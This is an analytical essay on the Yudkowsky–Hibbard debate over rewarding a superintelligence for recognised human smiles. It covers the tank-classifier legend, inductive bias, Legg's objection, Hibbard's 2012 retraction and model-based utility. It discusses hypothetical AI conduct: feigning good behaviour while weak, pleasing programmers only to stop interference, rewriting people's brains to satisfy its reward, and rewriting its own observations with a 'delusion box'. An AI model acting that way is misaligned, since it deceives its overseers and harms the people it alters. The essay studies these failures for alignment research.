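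He next imagines a network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asks whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a human smile. If a machine hard-wired to such code had the power, he asks, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" This network is simpler than Hibbard's recogniser, which would also take in voices and body language. It is also especially easy to fool, because every picture in its training set contains a real face, so it isn't trained to check whether a person is there.

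Yudkowsky raised the galaxy of smiley faces as a conditional question, but he is firmer in the paragraphs that follow. He repeats his 2003 argument that such a machine would seem to work while it was weak, and adds that by the time it has its own molecular factories, people can no longer change its code without its consent. He concludes flatly that it "produces catastrophic results" once it is cleverer than its programmers. It seems fair to read the smiley faces as one example of what a faulty recogniser might accept, and the catastrophe as his actual claim.

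### Whether the tank story is true

In a footnote, Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, since he had found no first-hand report. He cited two second-hand accounts, which describe different experiments. In Neil Fraser's 1998 version, the network looks for tanks behind trees, and the pictures with tanks are the cloudy ones. In a 2000 tutorial by Daniel Franklin and Philippe Crochat, the network distinguishes Soviet tanks from American tanks, and the Soviet tanks are the ones in bright sunshine.

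In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen looked for a primary source for the story, partly because Yudkowsky had lacked one. He and several others failed to find any for more than five years. The versions he collected, which go back to the early 1990s, contradict one another on nearly everything. Depending on the version, the network detects cloud, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War of 1991. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 paper, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word when he retold it in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman, who also searched for the origin in *Detecting Tanks*, considered a well-known set of military images as the source but ruled it out because the story was already in print by 1992.

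Branwen did find real research on tanks. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier, an ancestor of today's networks, to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the same group describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, the cue that fools the network in many versions of the legend. Branwen's best guess is that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s whether some such network might have learned the wrong thing. Nobody could follow up on the question once the work was secret, and people retold it as something that had happened.

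Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the point that more than one rule can fit the same examples, so the story need not be true. In the story, the rules "there is a tank" and "the sky is cloudy" both classify all 200 photographs correctly, so no score on those photographs can show which rule the network has learned. Holding half of them back for a test does not help, because tanks and clouds coincide in both halves. Real cases also exist. In one that Branwen cites, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, to see whether people would notice.

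Branwen's more damaging criticism of the chapter is that the legend exaggerates the real problem of biased training data and confuses it with the larger danger of machines that pursue the wrong aims. A tank classifier only sorts the pictures somebody gives it, and its owners discover the mistake as soon as the weather changes. Hibbard's machine would act on the world that its recogniser judges, so it would have a reason to seek out the recogniser's mistakes and produce more of them. The tank story therefore supports only half of the smiley-face objection, that a recogniser can learn the wrong rule without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky relies on his argument about what changes when the machine becomes strong to support the other half, that a powerful machine would exploit the wrong rule on an enormous scale.

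### Three complaints and a charge of contradiction

Hibbard replied on 5 June with three complaints. He said he had never proposed that the recogniser should be a neural network like the army's, so Yudkowsky was "conflating my idea with another, and then explaining how the other failed". He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers would be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. Finally, he said that he had moved on from hard-wired recognition in his 2004 and 2005 papers, and that Yudkowsky ought to criticise those.

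The complaint about neural networks is correct but not very strong. Hibbard's 2001 column prescribes no algorithm, but it mentions neural networks approvingly among the learning machines that researchers were adopting in place of hand-written rules. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that the problem applies to supervised learning in general and that Hibbard had not shown any algorithm that avoids it. He complained that anyone who has not put a proposal into mathematics can always say his algorithm will be different. He would have preferred to criticise AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning machine, because Hutter could not make that defence, but AIXI would have taken too much space to explain.

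The complaint about accuracy became Hibbard's main argument. He stated it most fully in Hibbard (2006), *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page he wrote for readers of the chapter. He argued that Yudkowsky's scenario assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy, as it must to cover the galaxy with smiley faces, but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard called this an obvious contradiction and took it as proof of Yudkowsky's "preference for drama over reason". He added that even simple neural networks can learn the difference between a smiley and a face, and that Yudkowsky must have known it. In his message of 15 June he repeated that it was inconsistent to assume a system fit to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley from a human, and that inconsistent assumptions can be used to demonstrate anything.

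On 7 June Hibbard had put the same point as a choice, asking Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or could succeed at intelligence and still fail at friendliness. Hibbard argued that the tank network was unintelligent, whereas the smiley-face machine was supposed to be intelligent in general but have "an absurd failure of intelligence" in the part that recognises people. If Yudkowsky thought that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, he should answer Eric Baum, who argued in *What is Thought?* that it could. If he thought it could, he should attack a strong version of the proposal, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, keeps relearning how to do so, and models what makes each person happy in the long run. Hibbard wrote that defeating a weaker version would show only that Yudkowsky needed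 one to make his case.

It is reasonable to ask a critic to attack the strongest version of a proposal. But Hibbard's strong version assumes that the recogniser judges as people do, and the two men's disagreement was about whether anyone could build such a recogniser.

The charge of contradiction also fails when applied to the 2001 design, because the source of reward is separate from the intelligent part of the system. The recogniser comes from a relatively simple machine and stays fixed, so the more capable machine can distinguish a smiley from a person while the recogniser still scores the smiley as a person.

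By June 2006 Hibbard was in effect defending a different design, with a recogniser as sophisticated as the rest of the machine. That is an improvement, but people judge a recogniser's accuracy on the cases they test. Suppose it misjudges one scene in every million, which would be far better than any human and good enough for ordinary scenes. A machine that could consider a trillion possible scenes would still have about a million misjudged ones to choose from if the error rate stayed the same, and it would need only one that was easy to manufacture.

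### "The AI is the code"

Yudkowsky understood Hibbard to be saying that a superintelligence would know what its makers really meant. He wrote that he had made a similar mistake himself for some years. People judge how stupid an outcome is by how far it is from what they want, so a galaxy of smiley faces looks like something only a fool would produce. But even a network the size of a galaxy, if trained on the army's photographs, would still have learned to recognize the weather.

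He answers that "The AI *is* the code", so the machine pursues whatever the code rewards. It does not receive the code as instructions that it can reject if they seem wrong. In his account, the young machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has reason to tell it that they do not count as smiles. Once it is a superintelligence it can make them, but the vast number of little faces outweighs people's frantic frowns.

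The opening step is the most important because it removes the hope that intelligence alone will repair a badly chosen goal. A machine that notices the gap between its reward and its makers' intentions needs some further reason to act on the intentions. The published chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic expands on this with a programmers' joke, the DWIM ("Do What I Mean") instruction. Yudkowsky allows that someone might one day write code that cares whether it is the wrong code, but that code could go wrong too. If the programmers defined "what I mean" as whatever leaves them most satisfied with the program, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains until they were completely satisfied.

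The claim about missing examples is weaker as it stands. Programmers can draw a smiley face long before any machine can build one out of molecules, and they could label a million such drawings as "not a person". Hibbard's remark that simple networks can learn the difference is right if somebody thinks of including the drawings. Yudkowsky needs the more modest claim that a superintelligence could make some easy-to-make object that no one thought to label. This is much harder to dispute, but it makes smiley faces a poor prediction of what such a machine would build, because designers have now heard of that case.

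The remark about frowns mixes two designs. A frown could correct a recogniser that is still in training. The hard-wired recogniser of 2001 has finished learning, so a frown only produces a low score, which the high scores from the little faces would outweigh, just as those from the mannequins would have.

Yudkowsky also mocked the request not to assume a poor implementation. By that reasoning, he wrote, he could claim that Friendly AI requires only a computer program, and leave the choice of program as an implementation issue. He thought Hibbard regarded the theoretical problem as fairly easy and the political one as the main difficulty. This reading was accurate, since Hibbard had drafted a regulation in 2003, before anyone had built the recogniser it would require.

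### Which paper to quote

Yudkowsky opened the same message by explaining why he had singled Hibbard out. The editors had asked him to quote particular people who held the views he was criticising. Most of those people had expressed them in conversation or on mailing lists, and he thought it unfair to hold a quickly written email to the standard of a paper. But Hibbard had published his views in what Yudkowsky called a "peer-reviewed AI journal". Yudkowsky had read Hibbard's book online and then searched the journal articles for a passage that put forward the same ideas.

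This description is wrong, and the error weakens the explanation. Hibbard calls the piece "this column" in its opening sentence, and it was closer than Yudkowsky supposed to the informal remarks he had decided to leave alone. Hibbard did not correct him, and himself called it "my 2001 paper" throughout the quarrel. He also misremembered its wording, telling Yudkowsky on 15 June that he had used the phrase "supervised learning", which does not appear in it. Still, Hibbard had published the column under his own name and repeated its main idea in a book and in the draft regulation, so Yudkowsky was entitled to criticise it.

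On 7 June Hibbard repudiated the statement that recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired. He pointed out that this was exactly the part Yudkowsky had quoted, and asked him to quote the 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky had said that he saw no relevant difference between the two proposals. Hibbard replied that, if so, a scenario based on the later papers would demonstrate the argument better and be fairer to him. This is a good point, because if the objection defeats both designs equally, it is just as strong when applied to the one Hibbard still held.

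Hibbard made the repudiation less clear by adding that he was not sure a hard-wired recogniser would inevitably end badly. He thought the machine might understand that people would be happier if they could change their physical form and still count as human, and might modify itself accordingly. Yudkowsky concluded on 12 June that Hibbard was not really alarmed by his old idea.

Yudkowsky refused to change the quotation. He wrote that he was using a published idea as an example of failure, not presenting Hibbard's current views, and that the 2004 paper had no paragraph that would introduce the idea as clearly to an outsider. He asked whether Hibbard would have objected to the same quotation in a chapter that praised it. He thought Hibbard should accept the use of an old mistake as a warning to others, and insist only on a footnote saying that Hibbard too now thought it a terrible idea. Yudkowsky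 had written on 6 June that he would ask for much the same if someone quoted *Creating Friendly AI* as an example of what not to do. He promised a footnote saying that the proposal had changed to a two-layer system and citing the 2004 paper. Hibbard was sorry about the refusal but thanked him for the footnote. Hibbard added that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 design, though he saw no chance of that.

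The footnote in the published chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic does less than Yudkowsky had promised. It reports that Hibbard read a draft and that he denies the tank analogy applies to reinforcement learning in general, and it points to both men's replies. It then says that "Hibbard's model recommends a two-layer system", and describes the two-process design in one sentence. It does not say that this design replaced the one in the quotation, or that Hibbard had repudiated the hard-wired recogniser, so a reader could easily think they were the same proposal. The footnote does not cite the 2004 paper, although the paper is in the chapter's reference list. It also does not mention the charge of contradiction, which a reader could find only on Hibbard's web page. The chapter gives the address of that page for Yudkowsky's reply as well.

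## The argument about learned categories, 2006 to 2008

In June 2006 Hibbard argued that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky agreed but replied that this did not help. He first explained why in his message of 12 June 2006, which Hibbard kept on his web site with the rest of the correspondence. He developed the argument in *Magical Categories*, an August 2008 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. This argument is the strongest form of the smiley-face objection because it does not require the machine to be stupid in any respect.

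### Telling apart and classifying

A computer can tell two photographs apart by checking whether their strings of ones and zeros differ anywhere. Classifying a photograph also requires a category. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side consists of 65,536 ones and zeros, and Yudkowsky pointed out that there is no 65,537th to mark the picture as a good example of a smile. It is a good example only relative to some category, which has to come from outside the picture.

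In supervised learning, a machine learns a category from labelled examples. Yudkowsky's illustration uses two sets of data. In the first, people have marked three smiles plus and eight other things minus, and the machine trains on this set while young. It meets the second set, which has no labels, after it has become a superintelligence. The table gives the 2008 version, with two ways of labelling all the items.

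| Items | People's label | Labelling the designer wants | Another labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: smiles 1, 2 and 3 | + | + | + |
| First set: four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | − | − | − |
| Second set: smile 4 | none | + | + |
| Second set: two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two molecular factories | none | − | − |
| Second set: two molecular smiley faces | none | − | + |

Both labellings match the people's labels on all eleven training examples, so no test on those examples can separate them. They differ only over the molecular smiley faces. The second set has eleven items with two possible labels each, so there are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ ways to label it, all consistent with the first set. The machine can easily detect that a molecular smiley face differs from smile 1, but smile 4 differs from smile 1 too. The machine has to learn which differences matter from the examples,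 and these examples don't give it enough information to do so.

The negative examples in the 2006 version included dogs, cats, boats and a car but no frowns, so the category "human face" would have fitted the data as well as "smile" did. Yudkowsky added frowns to the negative examples in 2008, which ruled out "human face".

Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to imagine a machine that recognises people as accurately as any human does. Yudkowsky thought this wording made the right answer sound like a feature of the data, and proposed "classify in the same way humans do" instead. Hibbard accepted the change three days later. This was a larger concession than it seems, because accuracy sounds like something that greater intelligence would bring by itself, while a machine can match people's way of classifying only if it learns something about people.

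### Counting the categories

Yudkowsky supported the example with a counting argument, illustrated here with a very small image. If an image is two pixels by two and each pixel is black or white, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible images. A category is any division of those images into members and non-members, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible categories. If a teacher labels six of the images, a category that fits the labels can still include or exclude each of the other ten, which leaves $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ categories. For each unlabelled image, 512 of these include it and 512 exclude it, so a learner that gave every remaining category an equal vote would get a tie on every new image.

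For an image of $n$ pixels and a teacher who labels $m$ different images, the numbers are

$$\text{images} = 2^{n}, \qquad \text{categories} = 2^{2^{n}}, \qquad \text{categories that still fit} = 2^{\,2^{n}-m}$$

For the picture 256 pixels on a side, $n$ is 65,536, which happens to equal the number of categories for the small image. The number of possible pictures, $2^{65{,}536}$, has 19,729 digits, and the number of categories is 2 raised to the number of pictures. A billion labelled pictures would reduce that exponent by a billion, a negligible fraction. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* that possible categories vastly outnumber possible things. In the 2008 essay he concluded that a learner with no preference among categories would need $2^{65{,}536}$ labelled examples to single one out. The teacher would therefore have to label every possible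 picture, leaving none for the learner to classify.

### A learner's preferences

When several categories fit the training data, every successful learner therefore prefers some of them to others. Researchers call this preference the learner's inductive bias, and they do not mean "bias" as a criticism.

Suppose a learner of two-by-two images considers only categories that depend on the colour of a single pixel. With four pixels and two colours, there are eight such categories. The teacher labels three images "yes", all with both top pixels black, and three images "no", all with both top pixels white. The bottom pixels vary enough that neither of them explains the labels. Only two categories fit, "the top-left pixel is black" and "the top-right pixel is black", whereas the same six labels left 1,024 categories open without this restriction. However, the two disagree about eight of the ten unlabelled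 images, those whose top pixels differ.

The large number of possible categories does not show that a learner will choose badly, because most of the 1,024 are arbitrary lists of images that no practical learner would settle on. If the number alone were proof, it would also prove that no program can learn to recognise cats. A commenter on the essay objected similarly that Yudkowsky's reasoning would imply that neural networks can never work, when they often do. The commenter suggested that a learner should choose the simplest category that fits.

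Simplicity helps a great deal, but it does not always pick out the category the designer had in mind. In the two-by-two example, the two remaining categories are equally simple. Another commenter could not say whether "tank" or "cloudy" was simpler in the army story, and noted that an anti-tank unit and a solar-power company would want different answers from the same photographs. In the 2006 message, Yudkowsky had imagined researchers who wanted a cloud detector and were dismayed to get a tank detector.

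Yudkowsky concluded only that a learner's bias "may not match what the user has in mind", a more modest claim than his numbers would lead a reader to expect. The count shows that something must produce a match, but only a study of actual learners can show how often one occurs. Most of the evidence has since come from systems that did not exist in 2008, so he needed some other reason then to expect a mismatch.

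### What the examples leave out

Yudkowsky's reason was that the boundary of "smile", as Hibbard used the word, depends on what people want. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard rejected the molecular smiley face because he was using the word for a different purpose, to describe what a powerful machine should bring about. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard applied that purpose without noticing, and so took the exclusion to be part of the word's meaning.

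A harder example in the essay is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman who died in 2005 after a long legal fight over whether to keep her alive. Suppose a machine learns to tell living people from dead ones using pictures of ancient Greece. Nobody in ancient Greece kept breathing for years with so much of the brain destroyed, so a person who labelled the pictures by looking for breath would produce the same labels as one who looked for a working mind. The considerations that divided people over Schiavo did not affect the labels, so no learner, however intelligent, could recover those considerations from the labels.

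This is a better argument than the count because it identifies information that the examples do not contain. But it applies better to the Schiavo case than to smiley faces. People who knew all the facts about Schiavo still disagreed about what to do, whereas hardly anyone would hesitate over a molecular smiley face. The face is not alive and feels nothing, so a machine that had learned some biology could exclude it without sharing anyone's values. Values matter more in borderline cases, such as a person whom the machine keeps permanently drugged. Yudkowsky mentioned one such case in passing, a tiny artificial agent with its happiness counter set to an absurdly large number.

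Yudkowsky attributed two mistakes to Hibbard. The first is underestimating the complexity of categories that people form for the sake of something they value. The boundary of such a category depends on many values at once, and an unfamiliar case may require new moral reasoning. People do most of this without noticing, and they never list all the unfamiliar cases, so the category feels simple and therefore easy to teach. The second mistake, which Yudkowsky called anthropomorphic optimism, is expecting the machine to search for plans as its designer would. Hibbard would rank treating smiley faces as smiles near the bottom of any list of options, so he found it incredible that a superintelligence would do it. But the superintelligence would rank its options by its own standard. The essay's title refers to the "simple little words" that a designer who makes these mistakes relies on to supply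 everything the machine needs.

The charge of underestimating complexity is fair, since Hibbard had written that it should not be difficult for a simple machine to learn to recognise happiness. The charge of anthropomorphic optimism is a guess about his psychology. By 2008 Hibbard had justified his confidence on the grounds that people agree about classifications, which did not depend on putting himself in the machine's place. The essay links to the correspondence, telling readers that they "already got the important parts", but does not discuss this reason.

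Yudkowsky thought the problem was solvable, but not by adding patches. He wrote that designers would have to go beyond both labelled examples and written definitions. His mention of coherent extrapolated volition in the 2006 message hints at what he had in mind. This was his idea that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Such a machine would try to find out how people would have labelled the first set if they had understood more. Neither text explains how to build one.

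### Faces wired into smiles

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard succeeds and the machine learns a category that covers exactly the human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. When it becomes a superintelligence with its own molecular factories, Yudkowsky wrote, it would tear off someone's face, wire it so that it could not stop smiling, and make copies. The recogniser would still be correct, because every copy is a smiling human face.

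Better examples might have prevented the smiley faces, but they cannot prevent faces wired to smile, because the designer chose to reward smiles instead of happiness. Smiles are only a proxy for happiness, and the machine can produce them without making anyone happy.

Quite so crude a trick would not have fooled Hibbard's design, since his recogniser also took in voices and body language. But a machine that can wire a face can presumably control a voice and posture too, so the scenario is a problem for any recogniser that relies on a fixed list of outward signs. The trick fails only if the recogniser can somehow judge whether the person is really happy. One commenter on the essay feared a universe filled with genuinely happy humans more than one filled with smiley faces. That is an objection to maximising happiness at all, and it applies even if the machine has learned the category perfectly.

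Another commenter corrected Yudkowsky's account of the machine's early good behaviour. If the reward grows in proportion to the number of smiles, the programmers' own smiles add almost nothing to it. Ten programmers who each smile a hundred times a day would produce about 3.65 million smiles in ten years. A factory that copied a thousand faces a second would produce as many in about an hour. Once the machine can foresee the factory, it has little reason to please the programmers except to stop them from interfering. The commenter added that the machine might even tell them it had grasped the morality behind their training.

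### Hibbard's appeal to agreement

Hibbard answered the two-dataset argument on 15 June 2006 by pointing to people's broad agreement about classifications. He granted that some cases are ambiguous and that no machine will match every person's judgement. But he expected the machine to agree with people where they agree with each other, and he considered a tiny molecular smiley face a clear case. Yudkowsky had said that brute intelligence could not solve the problem. Hibbard replied that brute intelligence can learn the general consensus, and so can know what people mean in the same way that people understand each other.

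Hibbard gave two arguments for this, which are not equally good. The first starts from his view that the human brain learns by reinforcement. If reinforcement learning is enough to produce human intelligence, he reasoned, a superintelligence that learns by reinforcement will classify within the range of human opinion. To refute him, Yudkowsky would have to show, without assuming any particular algorithm, that reinforcement learning cannot produce intelligence. Hibbard understood reinforcement learning broadly, as a kind of problem that many algorithms can solve. He counted evolution as an example, because survival reinforces mutations, and science, because successful predictions reinforce theories.

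This definition is too broad for the argument to work. Evolution and a scientist both learn by reinforcement in Hibbard's sense, but they have very different inductive biases. People who agree about smiles have similar eyes, brains and upbringings as well as a common way of learning. Hibbard avoided the charge of choosing a bad algorithm by not specifying one, but this also left unspecified the inductive biases that determine how the machine will classify the smiley face.

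His other argument is that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people, as in the two-process design, will learn their consensus. This rejects the two-dataset example's assumption that teaching stops before the new objects arrive. People would not have to foresee molecular smiley faces, because they could label the first one when they saw it, provided they saw it in time. In the two-by-two example, one more label, on an image whose top pixels differ, would be enough to decide between the two remaining categories.

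The machine would therefore have to ask before it built very many smiley faces. A much later commenter on the 2008 essay suggested that a superintelligence, since it can tell that a smiley face is an unusual case, could put it in a third class, "unfamiliar", and consult a person. The commenter also noted that a machine that could not detect the feature people care about would not know that the case was unusual. The suggestion is good, and Yudkowsky's use of only two classes, plus and minus, does make the problem look harder than it needs to. But the machine must also have a reason to ask, and if smiley faces already score well, a "no" would reduce its reward.

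Hibbard's reply also has the problem of counterfeit agreement that Yudkowsky had raised in the same message. Consensus only covers cases that people have already considered, so it would have given no clear answer about Schiavo. Consensus also offers no protection from the wired smiles if the machine asks people only whether a face is smiling, because they would have to say yes.

### Legg's objection

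Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, defended part of Hibbard's position in the comments on the essay. *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of his thesis defence that June at the Swiss university USI, describes his subject as AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning machine. Legg agreed that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was too shallow to reflect the intention behind it. But he thought the key to intelligence might be the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, or concepts that capture what many different observations have in common. A superintelligence might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal. But Legg wrote that it was "not that stupid", and he did not think it would do so by accident, through failing to distinguish smiling faces from happy people.

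Legg based this on a definition of intelligence that he and Hutter had given in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It scores an agent $\pi$ by how much reward it earns across all the environments $\mu$ in a very large set $E$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An agent can score well only by doing well in many different environments, and Legg plausibly inferred that such an agent must be good at finding the structure in them. But each environment supplies its own reward, and the formula puts no moral limits on what is rewarded. This fits Legg's admission that an intelligent machine might have a bad goal.

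The weights also depend on the idealised computer that runs the programs. In December, Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of that computer. He also proved a "No Free Lunch" result for a finite version of the measure, meaning a result in which no learner does better than any other on average if every possibility counts equally. The paper is about measuring intelligence, but it supports Yudkowsky's view that a learner depends on its inductive bias, and it makes Hibbard's appeal to intelligence in general look less secure.

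Yudkowsky replied to Legg that the issue was still classification. A superintelligence would know that a smile on a half-burned face was an unusual case, but that knowledge would not settle whether to count the smile. He also argued that an object does not belong under a single deep abstraction, since an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. He added that Hibbard's problem is worse if the machine never confuses smiling faces with happiness, because it will go on pursuing the smiling faces. This is his most effective point against the 2001 design, in which the reward does not depend on the capable machine's own abstractions.

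Legg answered that he had meant distinguishing between categories, not just between pictures. The tank network had learned from a few examples that all shared the same flaw. A superintelligence, he argued, would learn from an enormous variety of sources, and so would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, which people can barely define. He suspected it would not be very hard to open the machine's "brain", find those models and make them its goals. This reverses Hibbard's order, in which the recogniser comes first. Legg's order is better because the reward would come from the best concepts available. But he gave no method for finding a concept inside a machine, and his plan requires people to keep control of a superintelligence until they have found it.

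Yudkowsky and Legg then argued about whether a machine would have any reason to learn human morality. Yudkowsky compared it to learning which substances are poisons. Poisons have no obvious chemical feature in common, because what counts as a poison depends on the complicated workings of the human body, and moral categories depend similarly on those of human judgement. Legg replied that he knew hemlock was poisonous from the story of Socrates, and had never studied its chemistry. A machine could likewise learn about right and wrong from soap operas, political debates and conversations between friends, and it would need to, because it could not explain human behaviour otherwise. Legg reminded other readers that the machine would not necessarily adopt human ethics as its goal.

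Yudkowsky accepted that the machine would learn what people believe is right, but denied that it would have any reason to work out what really is right. He gave the example of Bob, who believes that a safe he cannot open contains a diamond. Anyone who wants to predict or manipulate Bob needs to know what he believes, but not whether the diamond is there. A machine whose only goal is to get people to say "yes" has no reason to distinguish honest approval from approval that comes from cocaine or a flawed argument. By "right" Yudkowsky meant roughly what people would conclude if they knew the facts and had time to reflect. He allowed that a machine could learn most of what it needed for this by observing people, and that programmers might then find the remaining step fairly short, which leaves much less to teach than the essay had implied.

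Legg's reply denies that the machine's concepts would rest on a small and narrow set of examples. He seems to be right about molecular smiley faces, because people's existing beliefs are enough to exclude them, and Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence would know those beliefs. The diamond matters for harder questions, where people's beliefs may be mistaken. But Legg never denied that a machine could know exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else, and a superintelligence wired to Hibbard's 2001 recogniser would do so.

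## The error Hibbard admitted in 2012, and his later designs

In January 2008, seven months before Yudkowsky published *Magical Categories*, Hibbard gave his original idea its final form. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) argued that societies rest on the rarely questioned assumptions that everyone has roughly the same intelligence, much the same motives and a limited life. He expected technology to make all of these assumptions untrue, and proposed a new social contract under which any mind that wanted much more than ordinary human intelligence would have to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

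Most of the engineering, including the recogniser that keeps learning from human agreement, came from his 2004 and 2005 papers. But the bargain applied to people who enlarge their own brains as well as to machines, and it protected every intelligent mind, human or not. The recogniser would therefore have to classify "humans and other minds", which is harder than recognising people because nobody has encountered the other minds yet.

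Hibbard quoted Kurzweil's remark that a greater intelligence will always get round the measures of a lesser one. He proposed choosing the machine's motives so that it would not want to. His plan therefore depended heavily on choosing the right motives, and four years later he decided that he had chosen the wrong ones.

### The September 2012 note

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) withdrew his proposal. The column had been mainly about politics, he wrote, but it had also informally described a technical solution, which he had cleaned up in 2004 and 2008. The error was that the machine would maximise its reward by changing people until they were easier to satisfy. In 2006 he had repudiated the hard-wired recogniser but defended the two-process design that replaced it. The 2012 admission goes much further, because it covers both designs and the 2008 paper.

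Hibbard credited the general problem to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI and Daniel Dewey's 2011 conference paper, *Learning What to Value*. Hibbard (2014) summarised both in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Hutter had discussed how a machine rewarded by people might manipulate or threaten them. Dewey had discussed machines that alter their surroundings to collect reward, whether or not they achieve what people wanted. People are part of a machine's surroundings, so Hibbard's error is a special case of Dewey's problem.

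In the last paragraph of the note, Hibbard repeated that the smiley-face claim was mistaken and pointed readers to his earlier reply. He added that the argument was "now moot" because he had admitted the "true error" in his 2001 idea.

### Why a perfect recogniser does not help

How satisfied someone is depends on her circumstances and also on what it takes to satisfy her. Let $c$ stand for the circumstances, $p$ for the person, and $S(c,p)$ for how satisfied that person really is in those circumstances. A perfect recogniser reports $S$ exactly. Ordinary help improves $c$ and leaves the person, $p_0$, as she is. A machine rewarded for satisfaction can change both, and

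$$\max_{c,\,p} S(c,p) \;\ge\; \max_{c} S(c,p_0)$$

The left side can never be smaller than the right, because the machine can always leave the person unchanged. It will usually be larger, because the machine could make most people easier to satisfy.

Suppose a woman is lonely and bored by her job, and her satisfaction is 4 out of 10. The machine could raise it to 7 by finding her better work and helping her see more of her friends. It could also raise it to 10 by altering her brain so she no longer minds boredom or loneliness. She would then say she was satisfied, and mean it, for the rest of her life. But if someone showed her that future today, she would rate it 1.

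All of Hibbard's designs up to 2008 favour the alteration, because they reward the machine for the 10 and do not count the 1. This involves no misclassification, even in the two-process design. That design checks its judgements against other people's, but if the question is whether the altered woman is satisfied, the correct answer is yes. Giving more weight to the long term makes the alteration more attractive. Over forty years it earns 400 points against 280 for the better job, and the effort of a single operation hardly matters.

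### Drugs and alterations

The happiness drug that Yudkowsky described in 2003 also changes people instead of their lives. Hibbard rejected that objection, but his reasons always depended on something being wrong with the drugged life. Either misery would follow, or the person would plainly lack love, work and friends. The abstract of *The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence* gives the same reasoning and presents long-term weighting as the protection against "degenerate behaviors such as drug use".

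An alteration need not have any such defect. The altered woman can keep her job and chat to her neighbours, and her satisfaction lasts. Unlike the drug, which changes how she feels, the alteration changes what she wants from life, so it can pass Hibbard's test of long-term life satisfaction. He had introduced that test partly to rule out the drug, and it does, but it doesn't solve this subtler problem.

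Hibbard's critics had come very close to identifying the subtler error. Yudkowsky's chapter, published in 2008, included the example of a superintelligence that rewrites its programmers' brains. Hibbard's note mentions neither this example nor the drug. He reasonably credited Hutter and Dewey, who had stated the problem for reward-driven machines in general, but the particular case had been available to him for some time.

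A ban on changing people would not be a sensible remedy, because teaching and friendship change people too. The abstract even suggests amending the social contract so that people could augment their minds only if they allowed their values to be changed. The difficulty is deciding which changes are acceptable, and Hibbard's later work leaves that decision to people as they are before the change.

### Utility from a model of the world

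He began with a different failure, in which a machine deceives itself. In 2011 Ring and Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets a machine rewrite its observations before they reach it. They argued that a reinforcement learner would use the box because it can show the learner the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability the machine assigns to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $\bar r P + (1-P)$. If $\bar r$ is 0.8, using the box is worth more once $P$ exceeds about 0.83, and the machine can raise $P$ almost to 1 by exploring.

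Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the machine compute utility from a learned model of the world instead of from its observations. For example, he could not see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he inferred from this that they were reasonably happy. Watching a film would not change that belief, because he knew films are make-believe.

Let $h$ be the history of everything the machine has done and observed. Let $q$ be a program that might describe the world, $\rho(q)$ its probability before any evidence, which is higher for shorter programs, and $P(h \mid q)$ the probability that $q$ would produce the observations in $h$. The machine first chooses the most probable program, $\lambda(h)$, and then uses it to compute the utility $u(h)$:

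$$q_0 = \lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\, P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible history of the model's hidden states, such as where the dogs have been all morning. $P(z \mid h, q_0)$ is how probable that hidden history is, given what the machine has done and seen, and $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ is the score that the designers give it. The machine then picks the action $a$ with the highest value $v$:

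$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a} v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

In these formulas, $ha$ is the history with the action $a$ added, $hao$ adds the observation $o$ that follows, $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the model's probability for that observation, and $\gamma$ again sets how much the future counts.

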